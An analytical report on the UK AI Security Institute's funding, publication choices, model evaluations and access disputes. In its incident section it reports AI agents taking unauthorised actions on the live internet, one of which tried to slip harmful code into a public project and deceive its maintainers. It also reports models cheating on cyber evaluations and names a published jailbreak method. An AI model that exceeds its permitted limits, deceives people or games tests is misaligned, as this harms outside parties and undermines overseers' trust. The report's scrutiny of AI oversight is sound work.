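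Another Alignment Project grant had led to a paper by September 2026. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) was also funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and the later training that shapes its behaviour. Developers hope it will make good behaviour carry over to situations the later training did not cover. OpenAI, one of the Alignment Project's funders, had published its own study of how far the method generalises in March. The Alignment Project was therefore paying for an outside test of a technique that one of its funders was developing. Companies have less reason to pay for such tests themselves.

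#### What the totals mean

The official figures for the Alignment Project look inconsistent, mostly because different pages describe the same money differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which welcomed the first researchers, gives another version.

| Source | Sum | How it describes the money |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, July 2025 | Over £15 million | Backing for the fund at its launch |
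| UK government, February 2026 | Over £27 million | "Available" for research, supporting some 60 projects |
| AISI, on the first awards | £27 million | Total funding, including new partners |
| AISI, August 2026 | Over £27 million | "Awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round |

The rise from £15 million to £27 million came from new contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Whether the £27 million was awarded or only available matters more, because any money left over could have paid for a second round. If AISI awarded all of it to 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, well within the range of £50,000 to £1 million. The first round may therefore have used up all the money, leaving none for a second. This would explain why AISI dropped the second round, but AISI has not confirmed that explanation.

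AISI did not hand out all of the money itself. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Canada, reported that two of its projects in the scheme got their funding from a Canadian programme run by the research organisation CIFAR. The £27 million is therefore probably the total promised by all the partners, and may include Amazon's computing credits.

AISI has also run smaller schemes. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the Systemic Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, so they cost at most £4 million. They were for protecting hospitals, financial markets, transport and other systems that society depends on, so they did not fund alignment research in the narrow sense. Together with the Alignment Project, they total about £31 million at most, not counting the Challenge Fund, another AISI scheme for outside researchers.

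### Taking research money from a security body

The main advantage of grants is that they reach people who could not get security clearance or would not want it. The Brazilian researcher who might wait until 2033 for Developed Vetting could have applied from São Paulo in 2025, through any university there that was eligible for public research money. The UK government's notice defines eligibility by the kind of institution and requires neither a particular nationality nor security clearance. Somebody who would not work in the same building as former GCHQ staff might still accept a grant, although some researchers will refuse money from any body with "security" in its name.

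The funding comes with conditions that are ordinary for public research money. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* said applicants could be anywhere in the world "subject to due diligence requirements", which usually means checks on an organisation's finances and connections. Commercial companies had to accept additional terms from the funding partners. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund recipients have to report on their progress, meet financial and other targets, and attend regular meetings with the institute.

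The public notice for the Alignment Project has no terms on publication. Any clause that let AISI see a paper in advance or delay it would be in the funding agreement each recipient signs. Most grantees will probably publish freely, as the midtraining researchers did. But a researcher who finds a new way to make models misbehave may wonder whether a security institute would want her to keep quiet. AISI could settle this by promising in its next notice that grantees are free to publish, and naming any exceptions.

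Ministers influence the research mostly by deciding what the money is for. The project's official research questions are broad, but ministers emphasised AI adoption when they announced the grants. In February Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as the remedy. Research that exposes a serious flaw in a popular model would be valuable, but it would lower trust, at least for a time. If ministers came to judge the project by how many people used AI, AISI would have a reason to prefer reassuring work.

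Companies are also paying a large share. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also contribute. One of the seven members of the advisory board works at Google DeepMind. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) connected the new money with "questions over digital sovereignty", the worry that a country depends too much on foreign technology firms. OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects AISI chose, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

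This is easy to believe for the first round. Applications closed five months before OpenAI's contribution became public, and AISI then funded work on whether models can tell when they are being tested, which could embarrass any developer. A second round would have been a better test, because AISI would have chosen the projects knowing who was paying. Companies can also influence research without choosing projects, because many alignment experiments need access to their models. A professor who hopes for more credits next year may hesitate to criticize the company that supplies them.

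AISI could have avoided some of these problems by giving the whole budget to UKRI, which already funds research across the sciences and has no security role. Grantees would have had less reason to worry about secrecy, and ministers would have found it harder to interfere. But grantees would have lost access to AISI's alignment staff, who offer to discuss ideas with them throughout a project, and UKRI would have had to find reviewers in a field where experts are scarce. AISI was the better choice to run the first round. The case for UKRI will become stronger as the field grows and more people can judge proposals.

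Capture by ministers or companies would show first in which projects AISI funds. In later rounds, outsiders could compare the list of awards with the open problems that AISI's researchers have published, such as exploration hacking. If AISI stopped funding work on these problems and paid mainly for tools that make existing products more reliable, commercial or political interests would probably be the reason. Long gaps between a grantee's results and their publication would be another warning sign, although academic papers are often late for innocent reasons.

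### The departure of senior scientists

Two of the people who shaped AISI's research have left their posts. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now lists Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director, without dates or reasons. Irving's papers show roughly when he left. He listed AISI as his employer in the February 2026 paper on debate, but in the corrected version of the prover-estimator paper, dated 23 July, he listed an organisation called Resolution and noted that he had finished the work while at AISI.

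Irving's departure matters more for alignment, because he had helped to invent debate and was an author of all three AISI papers described above. The institute continued alignment research after he left. In November 2026, six AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber evaluations in July. They treated the incident partly as a failure of alignment and asked what it showed about other models, while stressing that better alignment is only one way to prevent such behaviour.

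Unlike a proof about debate, that research starts from something a real model did, and AISI was well placed to do it because the incident happened in its own tests. The newest theory of debate came in October from Li and three colleagues, none of whom was at AISI. Brown-Cohen, who works at Google DeepMind, is the only one of the four who also wrote the original prover-estimator paper with Irving. AISI may still have theorists working on debate whose results have not appeared yet, and in October it was advertising for someone to lead part of its alignment work. But on the published evidence, the lead in debate theory has moved outside the institute.

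The field has lost less than AISI has. Irving's proofs, mistakes and list of unsolved problems are all public, so researchers in Texas and California could continue the work without him or the institute, whereas only people with clearance to read the files can take over a classified project when a senior scientist leaves. AISI needs its own theorists to advise grantees and find holes in companies' safety arguments. If a year passes without a new theoretical paper by its staff, or if the alignment post stays empty, it will probably have lost some of that ability.

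## Deciding what to publish from sensitive tests

AISI can publish an alignment proof in full because nobody could use it to hurt anyone. Test results are riskier to publish, since a report that alerts the public to a dangerous model can also show an attacker which model to use. AISI therefore varies how much detail it shares, and it gives some results only to a few officials. It has explained its reasons in general terms, but no public document seems to identify who decides.

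### What AISI shares, and with whom

The most open part of AISI's work is its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its testing tool, for anyone to use. An evaluator writes a set of tasks and decides what the model may use, such as internet access or file storage. Inspect then runs the model through the tasks, over many messages if necessary, and can have a second model grade the answers. AISI writes its own tests in Inspect, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, so outsiders can examine the testing software even when the questions are secret. In November 2024 AISI also released dozens of ready-made tests.

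AISI publishes some research on dangerous subjects. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to get past the safeguards of the best-defended models. A jailbreak is any technique that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI evidently judged that publishing this one would help developers more than attackers.

Some reports give results for a named model. AISI published two such reports with its American counterpart in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. By mid-2026 it had published results for several newer models, including Kimi K3, which it tested with CAISI.

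AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released on 18 December 2025, pooled two years of tests on more than 30 systems without naming any of them. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared its results inside government and with AI companies until then. Companies, national security partners and foreign governments still receive findings directly, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

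| How open | Example | Date | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Inspect | April 2024 | Run it, read the code and change it |
| Research papers | Boundary Point Jailbreaking | February 2026 | Read the method and dispute it |
| Tests of a named model | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Compare the result with the developer's claims |
| Pooled findings | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | December 2025 | See the trend, but not which model did what |
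| Shared with companies and governments | Most results from AISI's first two years | 2023 to 2025 | Nothing, unless AISI publishes them later |
| Held back so far | Success rates of novices in AISI's laboratory studies | Mentioned December 2025 | Know that the studies exist |

Few people see everything, even inside AISI. Staff work in groups with named members, and each group can access only what it needs. AISI also gives a code name to every major AI company and every pre-release test, so that a message about a test reveals little to anyone outside the team.

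### The written policy

AISI's written policy on publication is very short. In February 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of the results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. That November it added that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

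There is a good scientific reason to keep test methods secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them harmlessly without removing the underlying ability. Published questions can also end up in the training data for later models, which might then memorize the answers.

The restrictions on results are less precisely defined. "Proprietary" information belongs to companies, and "national security" usually refers to what the agencies know, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything. Under the government's classification scheme, press interest can be part of the reason staff mark OFFICIAL material as sensitive, so a finding that embarrassed a minister or a company might qualify.

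The policy does not identify the person or committee that decides what to publish, set a date for reviewing decisions to withhold results, or include an appeal process. The director probably decides most cases, and an agency that has supplied information for a test will expect a say in what happens to the result. Outsiders cannot tell whether a minister or an AI company could also stop publication.

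In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security. If a classified test shows that a model can help with one difficult step in making a weapon, the developer needs to know which step so that it can train the model to refuse. But most of the developer's staff have no British clearance, and telling them the step would reveal what the agencies know. AISI could give a vaguer warning, but the developer might then block many harmless questions and miss the dangerous ones. AISI has not said publicly how it settled this.

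### The Mythos Preview tests

AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest public example of its work on a single model. AISI tested the model before Anthropic deployed it and published the cyber results in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The second kind of test used simulated networks called cyber ranges, which AISI had built because real attackers have to combine many such skills over hours or days.

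One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

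Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a cyber range focused on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

AISI acknowledged that the test ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks if it already had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

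The post covered only hacking, so readers learned nothing about whether the same model could help with a biological weapon. AISI also did not say when Anthropic had given it access, how long it had for the tests, or whether the company read the post before publication. Without that information, it is hard to judge how thorough the tests were. If AISI had only a few days, a longer test might have found more.

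#### The newer version

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer version of the model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as three successes against six would turn up in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence that it had improved.

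The May post also revealed an estimate that AISI had not previously published. To measure progress, AISI estimates how long each of its smaller cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and the Trends Report gave the same rate in December. By February 2026 its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, the figure published in May. Over a year, task length grows almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

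The Trends Report had presented eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so it was not misleading. But a bank that used the published figure to plan its defences in March would have expected far less growth than AISI did. AISI may have wanted to check the new estimate before publishing it, which is reasonable when the trend depends on only a few models. Still, three months is a long delay when the measured ability doubles in less than five months.

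Another figure that AISI published late was less alarming than the one already public. In the Trends Report, AISI used outside data to estimate that open-source models were four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, it published a gap of six to ten months in cyber skills, based on its internal tests of 2025 models. The two figures measure different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. But together with the doubling estimate, they suggest that AISI was not simply holding back the bad news.

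#### How others responded

Because AISI had published its figures, outsiders could use them to argue about Anthropic's claims. Sceptics had said that the company was exaggerating, noting that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathers all the public evidence the research group could find. AISI's results support the sceptics' first point, since GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Their second point does not contradict AISI, which had said only that the model could attack weakly defended networks.

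Other governments' reactions are harder to trace. Anthropic had not released the model publicly, so many of them would have had to rely on AISI or the company for information. AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in late May and a joint statement with Germany at the end of June, but it is unclear whether the Mythos results influenced either. By August, according to AISI, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had jointly called on organisations to improve their basic defences. AISI would have shared any fuller results with those governments privately.

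### The numbers from chemistry and biology

AISI published the name of the model it tested on The Last Ones, how many attempts the model made and how far it got. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives much less detail about chemistry and biology, although it includes some striking figures.

AISI had written more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best systems scored a little over 80%, almost 1.9 times as high.

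AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable version, compared with those who had only the internet. The report did not include the internet group's success rate. The published ratio would fit success rates of 5% without a model and about 20% with one, or 30% without and about 67% with. A security official would worry much more about the second case.

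The most important question is whether novices can carry out such work, not just write about it. AISI gave no figures on this. It said that in its internal studies novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This link is weak evidence that the model helped, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. AISI said it hoped to release more of these results.

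AISI said that it withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason to hide the tasks but a weaker reason to hide success rates. An attacker learns a lot from the name of a procedure that a model can teach, but not much from knowing that 40% of beginners managed an unnamed one. Elsewhere in the report, AISI gave the experts' scores on three tests with laboratory images without naming the tasks. If it published the novice results in the same way, other scientists could at least judge whether the effect was large.

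The report also left out the names of models with weak safeguards. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get past the protections against biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another that came out six months later. Naming the two systems would help a hospital choose between them, but it would also help attackers, and a company that expected AISI to embarrass it might stop giving the institute early access. AISI could name the weaker system after the company had fixed or withdrawn it, when the name would be of little use to attackers.

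AISI is more open about possible remedies. In October 2026 it published a study of filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Filtering worked well on open-weight protein models, but further training might undo it. The same day AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from limited information. If they can, a developer gains little by restricting access to the original tool. Both studies are also useful to attackers, but defenders need to know which protections fail.

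### The August 2026 disclosure

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's testing systems. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later.

The evaluation compared seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

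These percentages probably can't predict how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent that kept going, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did to measure a model's full ability.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and mislead its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited real-world effect. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project. The two organisations removed what the agent had left there and notified the users it had contacted.

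AISI admitted several mistakes:

- It had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general security checks.
- In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits.

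AISI also said these errors did not explain everything, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. It could not be sure whether an agent understood that its targets were real or thought they were part of the test. It promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a search for similar behaviour in past evaluations. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

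Despite its admission about internet access, the report does not explain why an earlier finding did not lead the AI Security Institute (AISI) to close the connection sooner. On 21 July, four days before the misbehaviour began, AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than trying to deceive a stranger, but it showed that models would look for routes their testers had not intended.

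#### How much credit AISI deserves

AISI called the episode "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Willison (2026), a software blogger, said more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions are fair, but AISI's focuses on the agents, even though the institute had connected them to the internet and turned off their filters. AISI also presented the incident partly as a success, saying that it existed to uncover such behaviour, although it had not designed the evaluation to look for it.

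Still, AISI does not appear to have tried to bury the incident. Within a week it published the numbers, named both models and described its own errors. In late September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it published an update on its security changes, including the work still to be done, followed by a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

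But AISI probably could not have kept this incident quiet. GitHub and several strangers online had seen the agents' work. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, and CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* covered AISI's announcement alongside another by OpenAI. A frank report therefore also made sense for the institute's reputation.

The August report is therefore only weak evidence of what AISI would do after a failure that outsiders could not see. Suppose a chem-bio scientist sent a classified test to the wrong AI company. The company might never realise what it had received, the agency that supplied the information would want the mistake kept secret, and the 2024 policy would allow AISI to withhold everything. AISI could still tell the public that a serious incident had happened, when it happened and how many people it affected. A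 written promise to do that would be worth more than the August report, because AISI would have made it before knowing how embarrassing the next failure would be.

### Checking results that nobody can see

AISI's founding paper contains a strong argument against the institute's own secrecy. DSIT complained there in 2023 that AI companies carried out most evaluations themselves, and that governments and outsiders could not verify the results. It promised "publicly accountable evaluations" instead. Outsiders now have much the same difficulty with the results AISI withholds. If ministers rely on a private AISI test to say that a model is safe enough for public services, nobody else can check whether the test was any good.

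AISI can reply that the public doesn't have to trust an unpublished test as a guarantee, because it has said repeatedly that it never declares a model safe and that companies remain responsible for releasing their products. It can also argue that publishing everything would spoil the tests, help attackers and discourage companies from cooperating.

This is a good defence of withholding some results, but it does not show that AISI withholds the right ones. The lack of a certificate also does not help much when ministers act on the findings. Each of the four ways to check AISI's work without full publication has gaps.

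#### Comments from developers

A developer knows its model better than anyone and will probably complain if AISI gets something wrong, but it has little reason to report a mistake that makes the model look safer. It may also know very little about the test. AISI has said that evaluators need to protect their tests, for example by getting guarantees that the company will not record them, and that it wants to share results without revealing its full method. These precautions stop companies from training their models to pass, but they also make errors harder for companies to find.

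#### Parliament

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question ministers and AISI's directors in public, as Onwurah did by letter after the renaming in 2025, but its members do not normally see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, but its remit centres on the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear how much of AISI's work that includes. An agreement that names AISI as part of that remit would be a simple way to settle this, though the committee's members would also need technical help to judge whether a weapons test was sound.

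#### Freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for information it holds, and AISI is covered because it is part of a government department. Several exemptions limit what it has to release. The strictest covers information that came from GCHQ, MI5 and certain other security bodies, or that relates to them. Officials can withhold this information without considering whether the public would benefit from its release. They have to weigh the public interest before withholding other information that bears on national security. Further exemptions protect trade secrets and information that companies have given in confidence. People who are refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator.

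AISI can refuse freedom of information requests about its work with the NCSC much more easily than requests about its work with Dstl. This is because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is on the Freedom of Information Act's list of security bodies, while Dstl is not. The more AISI works with GCHQ, the less the public can obtain through these requests, even if neither organisation intends this.

#### Replication

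If other researchers repeat a test and get the same result, they don't have to trust AISI. This is quite practical for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and Inspect provides the software. The joint test of Kimi K3 provided some of this independent checking, since a second government was involved. Researchers cannot easily repeat the Mythos Preview tests, because they would need both Anthropic's permission and AISI's ranges.

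They can, however, compare AISI's trend with an independent one. AISI's analysis of METR's data on software tasks gives a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two organisations used different tasks and a slightly different selection of models, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

No such comparison is possible for the classified weapons tests, but AISI could publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld report on the day it was finished. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but if AISI released the report ten years later, or showed it to a parliamentary committee, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it. AISI already writes its methods and a draft of each report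 before it starts a test, so it could also publish a hash of that plan. Readers could later check whether AISI had dropped a question after seeing the answer.

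## What the institute's position depends on: ministers, company agreements and US consent

AISI needs a company's permission to test a model before it can decide what to publish about it. Most companies that build frontier models are American, so the US government can obstruct that access. British ministers can move, shrink or close the institute with little more than an announcement. All of these limits affected AISI in 2026. Burnham's government abolished the department that housed it, Anthropic did not give it a new model, and the White House reportedly asked two companies to delay its access to other new models.

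### An institute without a law behind it

AISI is a directorate, a division of a government department, with no legal existence of its own. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects it from closure, and ministers created, renamed and redirected it without legislation. By contrast, Parliament passed an Act in 2022 to set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's backers, and ministers cannot dissolve that agency during its first ten years.

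Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government within weeks. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes in a written statement on 21 July, and they took effect the same day where possible, according to Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The government divided DSIT's functions among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet lists the move under the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister directly. On 30 November, the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

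The Cabinet Office has long housed the officials who coordinate national security policy for the prime minister, so AISI now works in the same organisation as people who use intelligence every day. The government also put security vetting in a new agency attached to the Cabinet Office, so a minister who hears that AISI can't fill its chem-bio posts no longer has to persuade another department to look into it. This change won't by itself shorten the wait for Developed Vetting.

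AISI's findings also reach the prime minister more easily. In December 2026 it published tests in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network. Burnham had already seen the results when he spoke to MPs about AI the day before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* (2026). He had also asked AISI to publish its directors' letter, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Narayan, the AI minister, has a seat at the cabinet table.

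But the Cabinet Office is also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office leads on overall strategy, and its stated purpose is to unlock AI's opportunities for growth and public services. If AISI found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of officials used, the same ministers would have to answer for both the flaw and the decision to use the model. DSIT, which also promoted AI, had much the same conflict before the move.

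A prime minister's interest in AI can also fade. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. The journalist Tom Ough argued in the same article that it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI to change this. AISI was therefore close to a prime minister who had other priorities for four months. A later prime minister might lose interest again, and AISI no longer has a technology secretary to argue for it.

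AISI's record is a reason not to worry too much. It has continued under three prime ministers from two parties without any legal protection, and its funding has grown.

### How much money, and for how long

DSIT's last published plan gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The plan was a cut of about 9% even before inflation, and a flat £60 million buys less each year as prices rise. DSIT (2025) said in a footnote that the money was to maintain current operations. The four years add up to £240 million, the sum the government had promised in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

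The October 2026 Budget changed this. The announcements that followed are easy to count twice, because ministers grouped the same money in different ways.

| Announcement | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | AISI's existing work |
| Treasury, 24 October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | More testing, research and technical standards at AISI |
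| Treasury, 24 October 2026 | £100 million | Not stated | A new AI Biosecurity Lab |
| Budget, 28 October 2026 | £40 million | Not stated | A National Agentic Security Unit |
| Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026 | £500 million | Not stated | Testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |

The £120 million is additional money for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years it covers, although it described another item in the same package as £10 million a year. If ministers spread it over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If they spent it in two, the budget would reach £120 million a year and then fall back to £60 million. AISI could hire permanent staff under the first plan, but doing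 so would be risky under the second.

The Budget four days later confirmed the sum, and AISI received no further money by name in November. The £500 million that Burnham's office mentioned almost certainly includes the £120 million, since the office was describing what the Budget had already provided. The trade body techUK counted at least £415 million for AI security in *Budget Bytes* (2026), and AISI's share was less than a third of that.

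The new National Agentic Security Unit will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Only a few weeks earlier, AISI and the NCSC were given the job of working out how the government should respond to such incidents. It is unclear whether the unit will take over that work, employ AISI's staff or compete with it for recruits.

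Even without the October increase, AISI is well funded compared with similar bodies. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies a budget of about $80 million (£60 million) for AISI, so the comparison excludes the increase. But AISI also has more to do. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and AISI has to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

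### What companies agree to

The main developers give AISI access to their models before they go on sale, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express. AISI tests the models and tells the companies about problems in time for them to fix some before launch. AISI calls its latest research agreement with Google DeepMind a memorandum of understanding (MOU). An MOU usually records what the two sides intend to do, and neither can enforce it in court.

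The agreements give AISI more than faster access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models ran without their usual safeguards in the December tests, so AISI could see everything they were able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Without an agreement, AISI could still buy ordinary access to most models on the day of release, but it would learn more about how well the safeguards hold than about the danger if someone gets round them or steals the model.

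Companies get something in return:

- AISI finds faults that their own staff have missed. It has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a commentary on the institute's future.
- Some of its testers know things about weapons and attackers that no company can lawfully find out.
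- A company can point to the tests when critics accuse it of carelessness. After the December results, OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

AISI has the weaker bargaining position. Only legislation could give it the power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Without legislation, it also can't insist on a date, a minimum testing period, a version without safeguards or a reason for a refusal.

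The government's other dealings with the companies may make it harder to press them. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the increase in AISI's funding. There is no sign that either company has used the offer to win better treatment from AISI, but a minister would consider the offer before publicly criticising a company for withholding a model.

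### The dispute of September and October 2026

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous sources, so the table separates on-the-record statements by officials or companies from newspaper reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the year | The US government stops Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals | Bloomberg's report |
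| September | AISI does not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | AISI's published letter |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Public launches |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models from British testers until a US review | Two anonymous sources; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
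| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has restored access | Press report |
| 12 October | Narayan says AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Minister on the record |
| 1 December | AISI publishes tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI and OpenAI on the record |

AISI explained the absence of Mythos 5.1 in a letter it published in September, saying Anthropic had made clear to it that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation for not sharing it, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, which carried the story. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic could have told AISI who had access without saying why.

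Politico's report was about new models more generally. According to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, it cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. They said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The official also gave a simpler reason, that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

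That last claim is hard to check. AISI had tested Mythos Preview before its deployment in April, and the official may have meant only that American reviewers always went first. In that case the September request would have made an existing queue longer or stricter. Reports also differ on how firm the request was. Politico described it as a request, whereas *UK to call for AI security* (Butcher, 2026) said the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing their latest models. A company can decline a request, though doing so has consequences, but the published accounts do not show that either company tried.

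The British government's September statement avoided saying whether AISI was still receiving new models. It described AISI as working closely with the US government and with companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic". Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied to Kelly's questions, so it is also unclear whether the request kept Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna from AISI before their launch. All three were already on sale when Politico published its story, so AISI could at least have tested the public versions.

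Butcher, citing the Telegraph, reported that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Narayan told reporters on 12 October that he was confident AISI could test the newest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", but he did not describe any lobbying. He added that someone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

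Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's article and the Telegraph's, so the actual interruption could have been shorter or longer. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 began earlier, and no public statement seems to make clear whether AISI has received that model since. The evidence for OpenAI is clearer. AISI says it had GPT-6.2 Astra before a release in mid-November, so OpenAI was again sharing at least one new model early.

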